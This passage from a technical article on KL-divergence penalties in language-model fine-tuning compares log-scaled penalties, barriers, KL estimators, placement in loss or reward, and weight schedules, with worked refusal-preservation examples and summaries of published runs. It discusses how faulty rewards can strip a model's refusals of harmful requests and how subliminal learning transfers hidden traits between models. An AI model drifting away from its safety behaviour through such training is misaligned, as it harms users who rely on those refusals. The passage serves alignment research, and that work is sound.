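Which outcome occurs depends on the details of the optimiser. Fine-tuning starts exactly at the reference, where log(KL) is undefined, so code has to add a small number inside the logarithm. Lin and colleagues add 10⁻⁸ to their task losses. If we add the same amount to the KL and use a learning rate of 0.01, the first step moves μ from 0 to 0.04. The penalty's gradient there has a magnitude of about 50, against about 4 for the task's gradient in the opposite direction, so the second step moves μ to −0.42. μ keeps oscillating around the reference unless a step lands beyond 0.59, after which it moves to 3.41. Smaller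 steps would reduce the oscillation, but μ would still end up either near the reference or at 3.41.

### Adding one inside the logarithm

The usual repair is to penalise β log(1 + KL), which is zero at the reference and has no singularity there. The effective weight is β/(1 + KL), so the penalty has its full strength at the reference, half of it at 1 nat and a tenth at 9 nats. In the toy model, training settles where

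μ − m + βμ/(1 + μ²/2) = 0

Solving this numerically for β = 1 gives the following drifts. The last column shows how much of the unpenalised drift the logarithmic penalty prevents. A linear penalty of the same weight always prevents 75%.

| Distance to the task, m | No penalty (nats) | Linear penalty (nats) | log(1 + KL) penalty (nats) | Drift prevented by log(1 + KL) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
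| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.14 | 72% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 58% |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 23% |
| 8 | 32 | 8 | 30.0 | 6% |

The two penalties have almost the same effect on a nearby task, but the logarithmic penalty has very little effect on a distant one. A developer who tests β only on a nearby task would not see this difference.

A larger β helps, but the drift can then change abruptly. The table below shows the drift for m = 8 at four weights.

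| β | Linear penalty (nats) | log(1 + KL) penalty (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 9.2 | 0.31 | 1.1 |
| 8.9 | 0.33 | 8.7 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 12.9 |

Lowering β from 10 to 8 increases the drift about twentyfold under the logarithmic penalty and by about half under the linear one.

The jump occurs because the force of the logarithmic penalty is limited. A linear penalty pulls μ back with a force of βμ, which keeps growing with distance. The logarithmic penalty's force is βμ/(1 + μ²/2), which peaks at 0.71β when the drift reaches 1 nat and then weakens. The task pulls the other way with a force of m − μ, which also weakens as μ approaches m. At β = 10 the two forces balance before the peak, so the model stops early. At β = 8 the penalty is too weak to stop it there, and the model continues until the task's force has weakened enough for the two to balance.

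For m = 8, the switch happens at β = 9. A run starting from the reference settles at slightly under 2 nats if β is just above 9, and at slightly over 8 nats if β is just below it. No fixed β makes training settle between 2 and about 5.2 nats, because every balance point in that range is a maximum of the loss. A controller that scales β up or down to reach a target of 3 nats would therefore keep overshooting it.

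The toy model probably exaggerates how sharp the jump is, because it can move in only one direction and its KL has no upper bound. A real model changes many behaviours at once, and they may not all jump at the same β. In the two-outcome refusal example, the reverse KL cannot exceed 2.30 nats, so the effective weight never falls below 0.30β. Longer answers can have a much larger KL if the code sums it over tokens.

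Adding 1 also brings back the dependence on units that the logarithm was supposed to remove. The penalty starts to fade at around 1 nat, but 1 nat per token is much more drift than 1 nat per answer. Kishino and colleagues measured about 1.1 nats per token and 270 nats per text for their median fine-tuned model. At those values, the effective weight would be 0.48β if the code averages over tokens before taking the logarithm, or 0.004β for each nat of the total if it sums over the whole text first.

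Kishino and colleagues also compared models of different types. The median divergence was 2.2 bits per byte, 5.5 times the median between a base model and its fine-tuned version. On a text of their average length, that is about 1,480 nats, compared with 270 for fine-tuning. The logarithms of these numbers are 7.3 and 5.6, so the penalty for replacing the model with one of an entirely different type would be only 30% larger than the penalty for ordinary fine-tuning.

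### Logarithms taken prompt by prompt

An implementation can average the KL over prompts and then take the logarithm, or take the logarithm for each prompt and then average. The first option gives every prompt the same effective weight. The second gives the least weight to the prompts on which the model has drifted most, so those prompts get the least protection.

Suppose a developer measures drift on 100 prompts and finds 0.01 nats on 99 of them. On the last, a harmful request, the model's probability of refusing has fallen from 0.9 to 0.01, a reverse KL of 2.22 nats. Here is each prompt's weight under three versions of the penalty, before dividing by the number of prompts.

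| Penalty | Weight on each unchanged prompt | Weight on the changed prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| log(1 + average KL) | 0.97β | 0.97β |
| Average of log(1 + KL) | 0.99β | 0.31β |
| Average of log(KL) | 100β | 0.45β |

With log(KL), a nat of drift on an unchanged prompt raises the penalty over 200 times as much as a nat on the prompt where the refusal has disappeared.

Per-prompt logarithms also penalise drift less when it is concentrated in a few prompts than when it is spread out. If two prompts drift 2 nats each, the total penalty is 2 log 3 = 2.20, but if one drifts 4 nats and the other doesn't drift, the total is log 5 = 1.61. A linear penalty gives the same total in both cases. The logarithm is therefore a bad fit for a developer who wants to keep refusals, because the optimiser can lower the penalty by concentrating drift so that one behaviour is lost and the others are almost unchanged.

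Taking the logarithm after averaging avoids this only if the average covers enough prompts. Training code usually averages over a small batch. When a batch contains a badly drifted prompt, the batch's average KL rises and the penalty weakens for that step. With one prompt per batch, the two options are identical.

### The case for log(1 + KL)

The best argument for log(1 + KL) is that it barely differs from the linear penalty when drift is small. At 0.01 nats the effective weight is 0.99β, and at 0.1 nats it is 0.91β. In a run that stays mostly in that range, the logarithm changes little except to limit the effect of an occasional extreme value. For example, a formatting token to which the reference model gave almost no probability might produce a KL of 50 nats on one prompt. That prompt could dominate the update under a linear penalty, but a per-prompt logarithm cuts its weight to β/51.

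Taking the logarithm is a reasonable defence against extreme KL values when they are noise. But a large KL on one prompt may also mean that the model has lost the behaviour the penalty was meant to protect, and the logarithm reduces that prompt's weight in either case. Gradient clipping, a standard step that limits the size of the whole gradient, also guards against an excessively large update, without changing the prompts' relative weights.

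Reinforcement learning code often estimates the KL from a single sampled answer. This estimate can be negative, and log(1 + KL) is undefined when the estimate is −1 or below.

There appears to be no published language-model fine-tuning run that takes the logarithm of the KL penalty, and therefore no published comparison with the linear penalty. Recent supervised methods use the plain KL divergence. For example, *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) uses it to study whether anchoring reduces drift.

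*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) does almost the opposite of log-scaling. The method excludes tokens with high entropy and high KL from the task loss, but their KL still rose during training because updates for other tokens affected them too. The paper therefore applies a linear KL penalty specifically to those tokens, whereas a per-token logarithm would weaken the penalty on them.

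So far, the support for taking the logarithm of a reference penalty comes from the derivation and from results in multi-task learning, where the losses inside the logarithm start high and fall. Neither gives much reason to expect a logarithmic penalty to preserve behaviour better than a linear one.

### The logarithmic barrier

A logarithm can also make a penalty stronger as drift increases, if it measures the distance remaining to a limit. The logarithmic barrier for a limit of ε nats adds

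−τ log(ε − KL)

to the task loss, where τ is a small positive number. Its effective weight is τ/(ε − KL), which grows without bound as the KL approaches the limit. The similar name is misleading, because log(KL) relaxes as the model drifts and the barrier tightens.

In the toy model, training with a barrier with ε = 0.125 and τ = 0.01 settles at nearly the same drift for every task. The table compares the effective weights where training settles, with β = 1 for the other two penalties.

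| Distance to the task, m | Linear penalty: weight | log(1 + KL): weight | Barrier: weight | Barrier: drift (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 0.116 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.14 | 7.0 | 0.124 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.03 | 15.0 | 0.124 |

For m = 4, the barrier reaches a weight of about 7 during training. A developer using a linear penalty would have to know this weight in advance.

In *L3Ms*, Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2025) used barriers to fine-tune LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, to follow instructions while meeting limits on its average behaviour. A pure barrier is undefined once a model breaks its limit, so they used a relaxed version that follows the logarithm until the model is within τ² of the limit, then continues as a straight line with slope 1/τ. They reduced τ from 1 to 10⁻⁶ over the run, which gradually increased the penalty for breaking a limit.

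In one experiment, Dhillon and colleagues tried ten ranges for the average length of answers, and the model stayed within each one. With a range of 75 to 87.5 tokens, for instance, answers averaged 82.9 tokens, compared with 121.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. The task loss barely changed, from 0.805 to 0.811. In a second experiment, they set minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The barrier method met these minimums with slightly lower task losses than a method that learns Lagrange multipliers (0.814 against 0.822 in one case).

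None of these limits was on the KL, and the training did not load a reference model, which saved memory according to the paper. The experiments show that barriers can enforce average limits in language-model fine-tuning, but do not test whether a barrier on drift preserves earlier behaviour.

A barrier should suit reference anchoring in one respect, since the model starts at a KL of zero, safely inside the limit. Measuring the KL accurately near the limit is harder. In the toy model with m = 4, training settles only 0.0014 nats below the limit, so overestimating the KL by 0.001 nats would more than triple the weight. Dhillon and colleagues faced a similar problem with their scores and used a moving average over recent batches to estimate the distance to each limit.

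## How the divergence is estimated in code

Training code can't compute the exact KL divergence in the formulas so far for whole answers, because it would have to sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens. Reinforcement learning code therefore estimates the KL from the few answers that the policy generates for each prompt. With some common estimation methods, the training logs show a plausible KL curve even though the penalty has no effect or penalises a quantity other than the KL.

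Supervised fine-tuning mostly avoids the problem because code can compute the exact next-token KL on the dataset's text. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the text, so the text changes as the policy changes.

### Schulman's three estimators

Most code uses one of three formulas that go back to Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. Take an answer sampled from the policy π, and let r be the reference model's probability for it divided by the policy's, π_ref/π. (Here r is a ratio, not a reward.) The estimators are

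k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)²/2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

In the running example, the reference model refuses with probability 0.9 and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.5. If each answer is a single token, the estimators give these values.

| Sampled token | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | 1.8 | −0.588 | 0.173 | 0.212 |
| Comply | 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.295 | 0.809 |
| Average | 1 | 0.511 | 0.734 | 0.511 |

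The true reverse KL is 0.511 nats, so k1 and k3 are right on average. k3 adds r − 1 to k1, but r always averages 1 over the policy's own samples, so the added term averages zero. k2 is too high here. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives its average as half the variance of log r plus half the square of the KL, which is close to the KL only when the two models are close.

k3 is never negative and is usually much less noisy than k1. In the toy model with normal distributions, when the policy's KL from the reference model is 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 is 20 times the KL and that of k3 is about 1.4 times. Estimating the KL to within 10% therefore takes roughly 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3.

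That advantage can disappear when the policy is much narrower than the reference. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, sampled from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.2 and measured its KL from one with standard deviation 1. In four runs of 10,000 samples, k1 estimates ranged from 1.126 to 1.135 nats and k3 estimates from 0.66 to 0.98, against a true value of 1.134. k3 has infinite variance here, and the samples that would correct its average are extremely rare. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a policy, so a k3 curve may understate drift when drift is large.

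The formulas also assume that the policy generated the tokens. On any other text, k3 is still non-negative but estimates neither direction of the KL, according to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*.

A less noisy option is to sample the answer but compute the exact next-token KL at each position. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* introduces an estimator of this type. It requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, whereas k1, k2 and k3 need them only for the sampled token.

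### A good estimate can have the wrong gradient

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator that gives the right KL on average can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the model's weights affects the average of an estimator k in two ways. It changes the value of k for each answer, and it changes how often the policy gives that answer:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

Here E is the average over answers sampled from the policy, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights.

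Code that puts the divergence estimate k in the loss computes only E[∇k], because automatic differentiation treats the sampled answers as fixed. If the code instead subtracts βk from the reward, it treats k as a constant that the policy-gradient step multiplies by ∇log π, so it computes only E[k ∇log π].

To see what each choice gives, we need one fact, which is that ∇log π averages zero:

E[∇log π] = Σ π (∇π/π) = ∇Σπ = ∇1 = 0

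When k1 is used directly as a loss term, its gradient is ∇log π, because the reference model's log probability is a constant. This gradient averages to zero over samples from π, so the penalty adds noise but has no average effect.

Putting k1 in the reward gives the correct penalty, because E[∇k1] is zero and E[k1 ∇log π] is therefore the whole gradient of the reverse KL.

With k2 in the loss, the chain rule gives ∇k2 = log r ∇log r = −log r ∇log π = k1 ∇log π. This also gives the reverse-KL gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL.

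**k3 in the loss.** Here ∇k3 = (1 − r) ∇log π. The 1 contributes nothing on average, which leaves

−E[r ∇log π] = −Σ π_ref ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

This is the gradient of the forward KL.

Using k3 in the reward gives the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. The reverse-KL gradient is the sum of two terms, one from using k3 in the reward and one from differentiating k3 as a loss, and the loss term equals the forward-KL gradient.

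The next table applies these results to the refusal example, where the model has one adjustable weight, the logit for refusing. Each number shows how strongly the penalty pushes that logit up on average. A negative number means the penalty makes refusals even rarer.

| Penalty | Push when the model refuses half the time | Push when it refuses 1% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
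| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | 0.549 | 0.067 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | 0.890 |
| k2 in the reward | 0.281 | −0.074 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.149 | −0.823 |

With k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model once the refusal probability falls below about 0.27. When the model refuses 1% of the time, a refusal has r = 90, so its k3 penalty is 84.5, compared with 1.4 for complying. The larger penalty therefore falls on the answer that the reference model is more likely to give. The k1 penalty for a refusal is −4.5, which acts as a bonus. Negative values are inconvenient when measuring the KL, but in the reward they pull the policy back toward the reference model.

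### k3 in the loss has a different optimum

GRPO normally puts k3 in the loss. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, regard this as a bug. They point out that the r − 1 term, which Schulman added only to reduce noise, supplies all the regularisation. Multiplying r − 1 by any constant c would leave the KL estimate correct on average but scale the penalty's gradient by c.

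They also give the optimum that this penalty leads to when an answer is a single choice:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − R(y))

where R is the reward and λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the faulty reward from the first section, which pays 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, the optimal policy refuses with these probabilities.

| β | Reverse KL (k1 in the reward) | Forward KL (k3 in the loss) |
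| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.089 |

The same β protects refusals somewhat less under k3 when β is large, but far more when it is small. As β shrinks, the refusal rate falls roughly in proportion to β under the forward KL, but exponentially in 1/β under the reverse KL. The forward KL may therefore be better for a developer who wants to preserve refusals, even though it is the "wrong" direction.

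The penalty can act on refusals only if the policy keeps producing them. If the policy refuses once in 10,000 answers, about 90% of 1,000-answer batches contain no refusal. On those batches, k3 in the loss has almost no effect, and when a batch does contain a refusal, the refusal's gradient is very large.

### Answers with many tokens

Code usually computes the estimator separately for each token and then sums or averages the results. Tang and Munos show that using this as a loss gives only part of the gradient, because it ignores how an early token affects the KL of later ones. For example, opening a reply with "Sure" may add little KL itself but lead to text that is very unlikely under the reference model. A token-level loss penalises that text without discouraging the opening.

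Putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, provided that the code sums k1 over the rest of the answer before multiplying by each token's gradient. Liu and colleagues prove that putting k2 in the loss is equivalent, but they treat a whole answer as one choice, so their proof requires summing log r over the answer and then squaring the total. Squaring each token's log r separately gives only the partial gradient.

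k3 isn't practical for whole answers. If log r is 0.05 for each of 200 tokens, it totals 10, and k3 is about 22,000, compared with 50 for k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) ran into this with diffusion language models, whose training used likelihood estimates for whole answers. After comparing all three estimators on Sudoku puzzles, the researchers chose k2 because it kept training stable.

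### What happened in training runs

Liu and colleagues trained two mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B, on about 7,300 problems, always using fresh samples and β = 0.5. They then tested the models on mathematics benchmarks and on general reasoning benchmarks, mostly about science. The table gives average scores.

| Training | 7B: mathematics | 7B: general | 1.5B: mathematics | 1.5B: general |
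| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

Using k1 in the loss had much the same effect as using no penalty, as the derivation predicts. In the 7B run it was slightly worse than no penalty, because the model suddenly drifted further from the reference late in training than it did without one. Both k2 and k3 restrained the model, and k2 kept it closer to the reference than k3 did.

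Using k1 in the loss does not anchor the model to the reference, but it scores much higher than the two penalties that do. A developer choosing by benchmark accuracy would pick it and wrongly believe that the model was anchored at β = 0.5.

*A Comedy of Estimators* covers more values of β and both placements. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

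- With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every weight except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1 and at one lower weight, which is 0.3 in the text and 0.1 in a figure caption.
- With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every weight on both models. That is what one would expect from a penalty that can push away from the reference.
- With k3 in the loss or k1 in the reward, training was stable.

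Using k1 in the reward scored higher than the other stable option. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. Raising β lowered both models' scores.

The researchers also tested the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient. With β = 0.1, this performed better than using k3 only in the loss, whether the shared estimator was k1 or k3.

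These gains don't show that k1 in the reward preserves more of the original model. The policy trained with k3 in the loss had lower forward KL, and the policy trained with k1 in the reward had lower entropy, meaning its answers were less varied.

Comparing estimators at the same β is also a problem because each one restrains the model by a different amount. Tang and Munos avoided this by plotting reward against the KL actually reached. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics with β = 0.001, the correct gradient and k3 in the loss produced similar curves. They attribute this to the two directions of the KL nearly coinciding when drift is small. The gradients are also close in that case. At r = 1.1, k3 multiplies ∇log π by −0.1 and the correct gradient multiplies it by −0.095, but at r = 90 the multipliers are −89 and −4.5.

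The choice mattered much more when the models were far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimising the reverse KL on the 8B model's own answers, with no other reward. Using k3 in the loss barely reduced the KL. The correct token-level gradient reduced it more, and the full gradient for whole answers reduced it faster still.

Using the k3 estimator in the loss is probably harmless in a short run that stays near the reference model, but it is riskier in a long run, where a developer most needs the penalty.

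### Samples from an older policy

Training code often generates a large batch of answers and then uses it for several updates. After the first update, the answers come from an older policy, π_old, so the averages in the derivations no longer hold.

For k1 in the loss, the average gradient is no longer zero. It becomes

E_old[∇log π] = −∇KL(π_old‖π)

Minimising this loss increases the KL from the older policy, so every small departure from π_old grows. This may be why k1 in the loss became so much worse with several updates per batch. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that Qwen collapsed at every weight tried when each batch was used for four updates, and suggests the older samples as a possible cause.

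The standard remedy is to multiply each term by an importance ratio, w = π/π_old, which gives more weight to tokens that the current policy chooses more often than the old one did. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO applies this ratio to its reward term but not to its KL term. They propose replacing k3 with w × k3. Their full method scored up to six points higher than a strong baseline on competition mathematics. However, it also changed how the code limits large ratios and updated the reference model during training, so the KL correction may account for little of the gain.

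*DeepSeek-V3.2* uses the same correction. Since ∇w = w ∇log π, the product rule gives

∇(w k3) = w k3 ∇log π + w (1 − r) ∇log π = −w log r ∇log π

The terms in r cancel, and the average over the old policy's tokens is the reverse-KL gradient for the next token. The correction therefore fixes the direction of the KL as well as accounting for the age of the samples. For fresh samples, w equals 1, so multiplying by w leaves the logged KL unchanged, but it still changes the gradient from forward KL to reverse KL if the code differentiates through w. If the code treats w as a constant, the gradient remains (1 − r) ∇log π.

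DeepSeek says it made the change for stability. When the policy gives a token much less probability than the reference does, uncorrected k3 produces a very large, noisy gradient, and these updates accumulate and degrade sample quality.

k2 needs the opposite treatment. Its importance ratio has to be a constant, because differentiating through w would add an unwanted k2 ∇log π term.

These corrections leave some bias. A single token's ratio corrects for the choice of that token, but the text before it also came from the old policy. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that an unbiased correction multiplies the ratios of all tokens up to that point. That product can become very large (about 52 after 200 tokens if each ratio is 1.02), so most code uses the single-token ratio despite the bias.

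*A Comedy of Estimators* also tested much older samples, using asynchronous training with β = 0.005. Putting k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty, although neither gives an exact gradient in this setting. Runs with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward were again unstable.

### Choosing a setting and testing it

For a reverse-KL penalty, k1 in the reward is the safest default. It has the correct gradient on fresh samples, it was stable in every published comparison described here, and any importance ratio on the reward automatically covers the penalty too. Its drawback is that normalising the advantages can rescale it, as described earlier. *A Comedy of Estimators* lists the settings for three training libraries:

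| Library | Setting for k1 in the reward |
| --- | --- |
| VeRL | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

To put the penalty in the loss, a developer can use k2 on fresh samples, or w × k3 when making several updates per batch. Plain k3 in the loss is reasonable for a penalty close to forward KL, but its β needs separate tuning. There is no good use for k1 in the loss, or for k2 or k3 in the reward alone.

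The logged KL can't confirm that any of these settings works, because a short run also keeps drift low. Four checks are more informative.

1. **Swap the reference.** Compute the penalty's gradient on one batch, then replace the reference with a different model and compute it again. With k1 in the loss, the gradient stays exactly the same.
2. **Run the two-token example.** Feed 1,000 sampled tokens through the real loss code, with the policy at 0.5 and the reference at 0.9. The average push towards refusing should be about 0.549β. A result near 0.4β means that the code is applying the forward KL, and one near 0.149β means that k3 is in the reward.
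3. **Train on the penalty alone.** Start from a model that has already drifted, set the reward to zero, and check that the KL falls. Starting from the reference itself shows nothing, because the correct gradient is zero there. This check catches k1 in the loss but not k3 in the loss, which also reduces the KL, only more slowly.
4. **Compare with β = 0.** Train with and without the penalty for the full number of steps, then measure k1 on fresh answers from both final models. The penalised model should have drifted clearly less.

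In Liu and colleagues' 7B experiment, the fourth check would have revealed that k1 was used in the loss, because the model trained that way drifted further from the reference than the one trained with no penalty. The two models' mathematics scores, 41.8 and 41.4, would not have revealed the problem.

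## Schedules that change the weight, and references that move

Many training recipes change the penalty during the run. Some vary its weight, either on a schedule or by a rule that depends on each answer. Others keep the weight constant and replace the reference model with a newer copy. Any of these can alter how far the final model is from the original.

### Schedules fixed in advance

A schedule can hold the weight constant, lower it, raise it or cycle it. Researchers had earlier used rising and cyclical weights in variational autoencoders to address a different problem, a KL term that shrinks to zero (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*).

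The toy model from the first section shows how much the end of the schedule matters. The table gives the drift after 500 steps with m = 4, a learning rate of 0.01 and a maximum weight of 1.

| Schedule | Final drift (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| No penalty | 7.9 |
| Constant | 2.0 |
| First third of the run only | 7.7 |
| Constant for the first third, then falling to 0 | 5.4 |
| Rising from 0 throughout | 2.2 |
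| Last third of the run only | 2.1 |

A penalty that ends early in training has almost no lasting effect here, because the model then has time to end up where it would have without the penalty. A late penalty pulls the model back toward the reference. With a cyclical schedule, the final drift depends on where in the cycle training stops.

### Liminal training

In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's outputs picks up one of that model's traits, such as a fondness for owls, even though the outputs seem unrelated to the trait. Researchers have seen this reliably only when the two models start from the same weights.

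Liminal training is a schedule meant to prevent it. The first version, *Liminal Training* (2025), reported that the trait appeared in a sharp spike within the first 10 to 20 steps, which suggested anchoring the model early. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested the method more widely. Their loss is

cross-entropy + λ(t) × T² × KL(π_ref‖π)

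The penalty is the forward KL, summed over the tokens of the training answers. Both models use temperature T = 2, so the loss includes T². The weight λ is 1 for the first epoch (one pass through the data), then falls linearly to zero by the end of the third.

To make the training data, the researchers told a model that it loved a certain animal and had it solve problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They removed wrong answers and any that mentioned the animal, then trained the original model on the rest. They measured the trait as the probability that the model named that animal first when asked for its favourite. The table shows average gains in percentage points.

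| Model | Trait: ordinary | Trait: liminal | GSM8K: ordinary | GSM8K: liminal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +1.07 | +0.03 | +28.7 | +26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.03 | −0.11 | +14.9 | +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.32 | −0.14 | +12.5 | +13.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.86 | +0.32 | +34.8 | +27.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +13.32 | +4.14 | +23.9 | +25.4 |
| Average | +3.32 | +0.85 | +23.0 | +22.2 |

Liminal training removed about three quarters of the average trait gain with almost no average loss in accuracy. However, most of the trait gain came from Gemma, and Llama's accuracy fell by 7.3 points.

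The trait scores are averages over checkpoints throughout training, because the trait often rose and fell during a run. These averages are hard to interpret when the penalty fades, because a trait that appears only near the end barely raises them. A low score could mean that the penalty prevented the trait or only delayed it.

### Early and late anchoring

Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried constant weights of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on three of the models. As they lowered the weight from 10, accuracy recovered first and then levelled off, while the trait kept growing. A moderate constant weight therefore kept most of the learning and blocked much of the trait.

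Two early schedules, liminal training and a penalty applied only in the first epoch, gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the trait than the constant weights did. A penalty applied only in the last epoch and one that rose from 0 to 1 both did worse than the constant weights. Stopping training early, usually near the end of the first epoch, did not prevent the trait.

A second experiment used a teacher that always reasoned in French. The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned from the teacher's solutions, and the researchers then asked it questions in English.

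| Penalty | Replies in French (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, before training | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| None | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| First epoch only | 7.3 | 56.4 |
| Liminal training | 5.5 | 51.8 |
| Rising | 4.3 | 41.2 |
| Constant | 4.3 | 38.2 |
| Last epoch only | 39.1 | 42.0 |

The rising and constant penalties suppressed French at least as well as liminal training did, but accuracy was lower, which is unsurprising because the penalty was still at full strength at the end of training. The French scores are again averages over the run, so the score for the last-epoch penalty includes two epochs with no penalty.

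But averaging can't explain why the early penalties succeeded. The first-epoch penalty was off for two thirds of the run, and if the model had switched to French during that time, the average would have been far above 7.3%. The penalty's effect lasted after it was turned off, unlike in the toy model, where an early penalty has almost no lasting effect.

This is probably because a language model can fit the same data in many ways, whereas the toy model has only one best solution. Suppose a task only requires two numbers, a and b, to add up to 4, and b also controls an unwanted trait. If both start at zero, gradient descent on (a + b − 4)²/2 raises each to 2. If a penalty holds b at zero until a reaches 4, the task loss is zero and b stays at zero after the penalty ends. But if the penalty also slows a, so that a is only 3 when the penalty ends, a and b then each rise by 0.5 and some of the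 trait appears.

### A trait that came back

Liminal training failed in an experiment in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, ICLR 2026 workshop). The experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a small network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise.

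Over 100 runs, the student still recognised 55.3% of digits on average, compared with about 10% from guessing. With liminal training, it recognised 49.0%. The penalty slowed digit learning at first, but learning sped up again as its weight fell.

Kitkana and Arora traced this to a small overlap between the gradient for matching the teacher and the gradient for recognising digits. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, so they were almost perpendicular, but it was positive on 78% of steps. Removing the overlapping part from each update reduced digit accuracy to 10.1%, and the student still matched the teacher as well as before. Liminal training weakened the overlap only temporarily.

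Theory gives some reason to expect such an overlap. Researchers at Anthropic proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small gradient step on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher. The theorem covers only one step, but the MNIST experiment shows that the effect can persist over many.

Removing the overlap requires a gradient for the trait itself, so developers can't use it against traits they don't know about.

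### What a penalty that ends at zero can promise

A penalty whose weight falls to zero guarantees nothing about the final model. The last updates follow the task loss almost alone, and training that continues to convergence ends at a solution that also solves the task without the penalty. The schedule can only influence which of those solutions training reaches. This influence was enough to keep the student replying in English, but it did not keep the MNIST student from learning digits.

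The outcome seems to depend on whether the task loss still pushes the model towards the unwanted change after the penalty has faded, which is hard to know in advance. One test is to continue training for a while with the penalty weight at zero. If the unwanted behaviour keeps growing, the penalty has only delayed it.

The evidence for safety behaviour is weaker still. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably transfer misalignment through subliminal learning, so they could not test whether the schedule would prevent the transfer. They also did not measure whether liminal training preserves existing behaviour such as refusals.

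### Weights that vary by sample

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, set a different weight for each answer. Their method, ADRPO, uses

weight = β₀ − A

where A is the answer's advantage. Better answers therefore get a weaker penalty. In the language-model runs, β₀ was 0.04 and the researchers clipped A to between −0.04 and 0.04, so the weight ran from 0 to 0.08.

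With GRPO's usual normalisation, most advantages are far outside that range. If half the answers are correct, for example, the advantages are +1 and −1. The rule then removes the penalty on above-average answers and doubles it on the rest.

On Qwen3-0.6B, ADRPO ended with about five times the reward of GRPO with a fixed β of 0.04. On an audio reasoning test, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 68.6% before training, 74.2% with GRPO, and 76.0% with ADRPO. Doubling ADRPO's clipping range gave 75.7%, even though this lets the weight fall to −0.04, which rewards drift from the reference model. These comparisons used only one fixed weight, so a better-tuned constant might close some of the gap.

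Fan and colleagues did not test whether the language models kept their earlier behaviour, and the rule has an obvious weakness in preserving it. If a faulty reward favours complying with harmful requests, the complying answers carry no penalty, and only the refusals in the batch pull the model back towards the reference. The weight returns to β₀ once every answer complies and earns the same reward, but by then there are no refusals left to preserve.

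### Replacing the reference model

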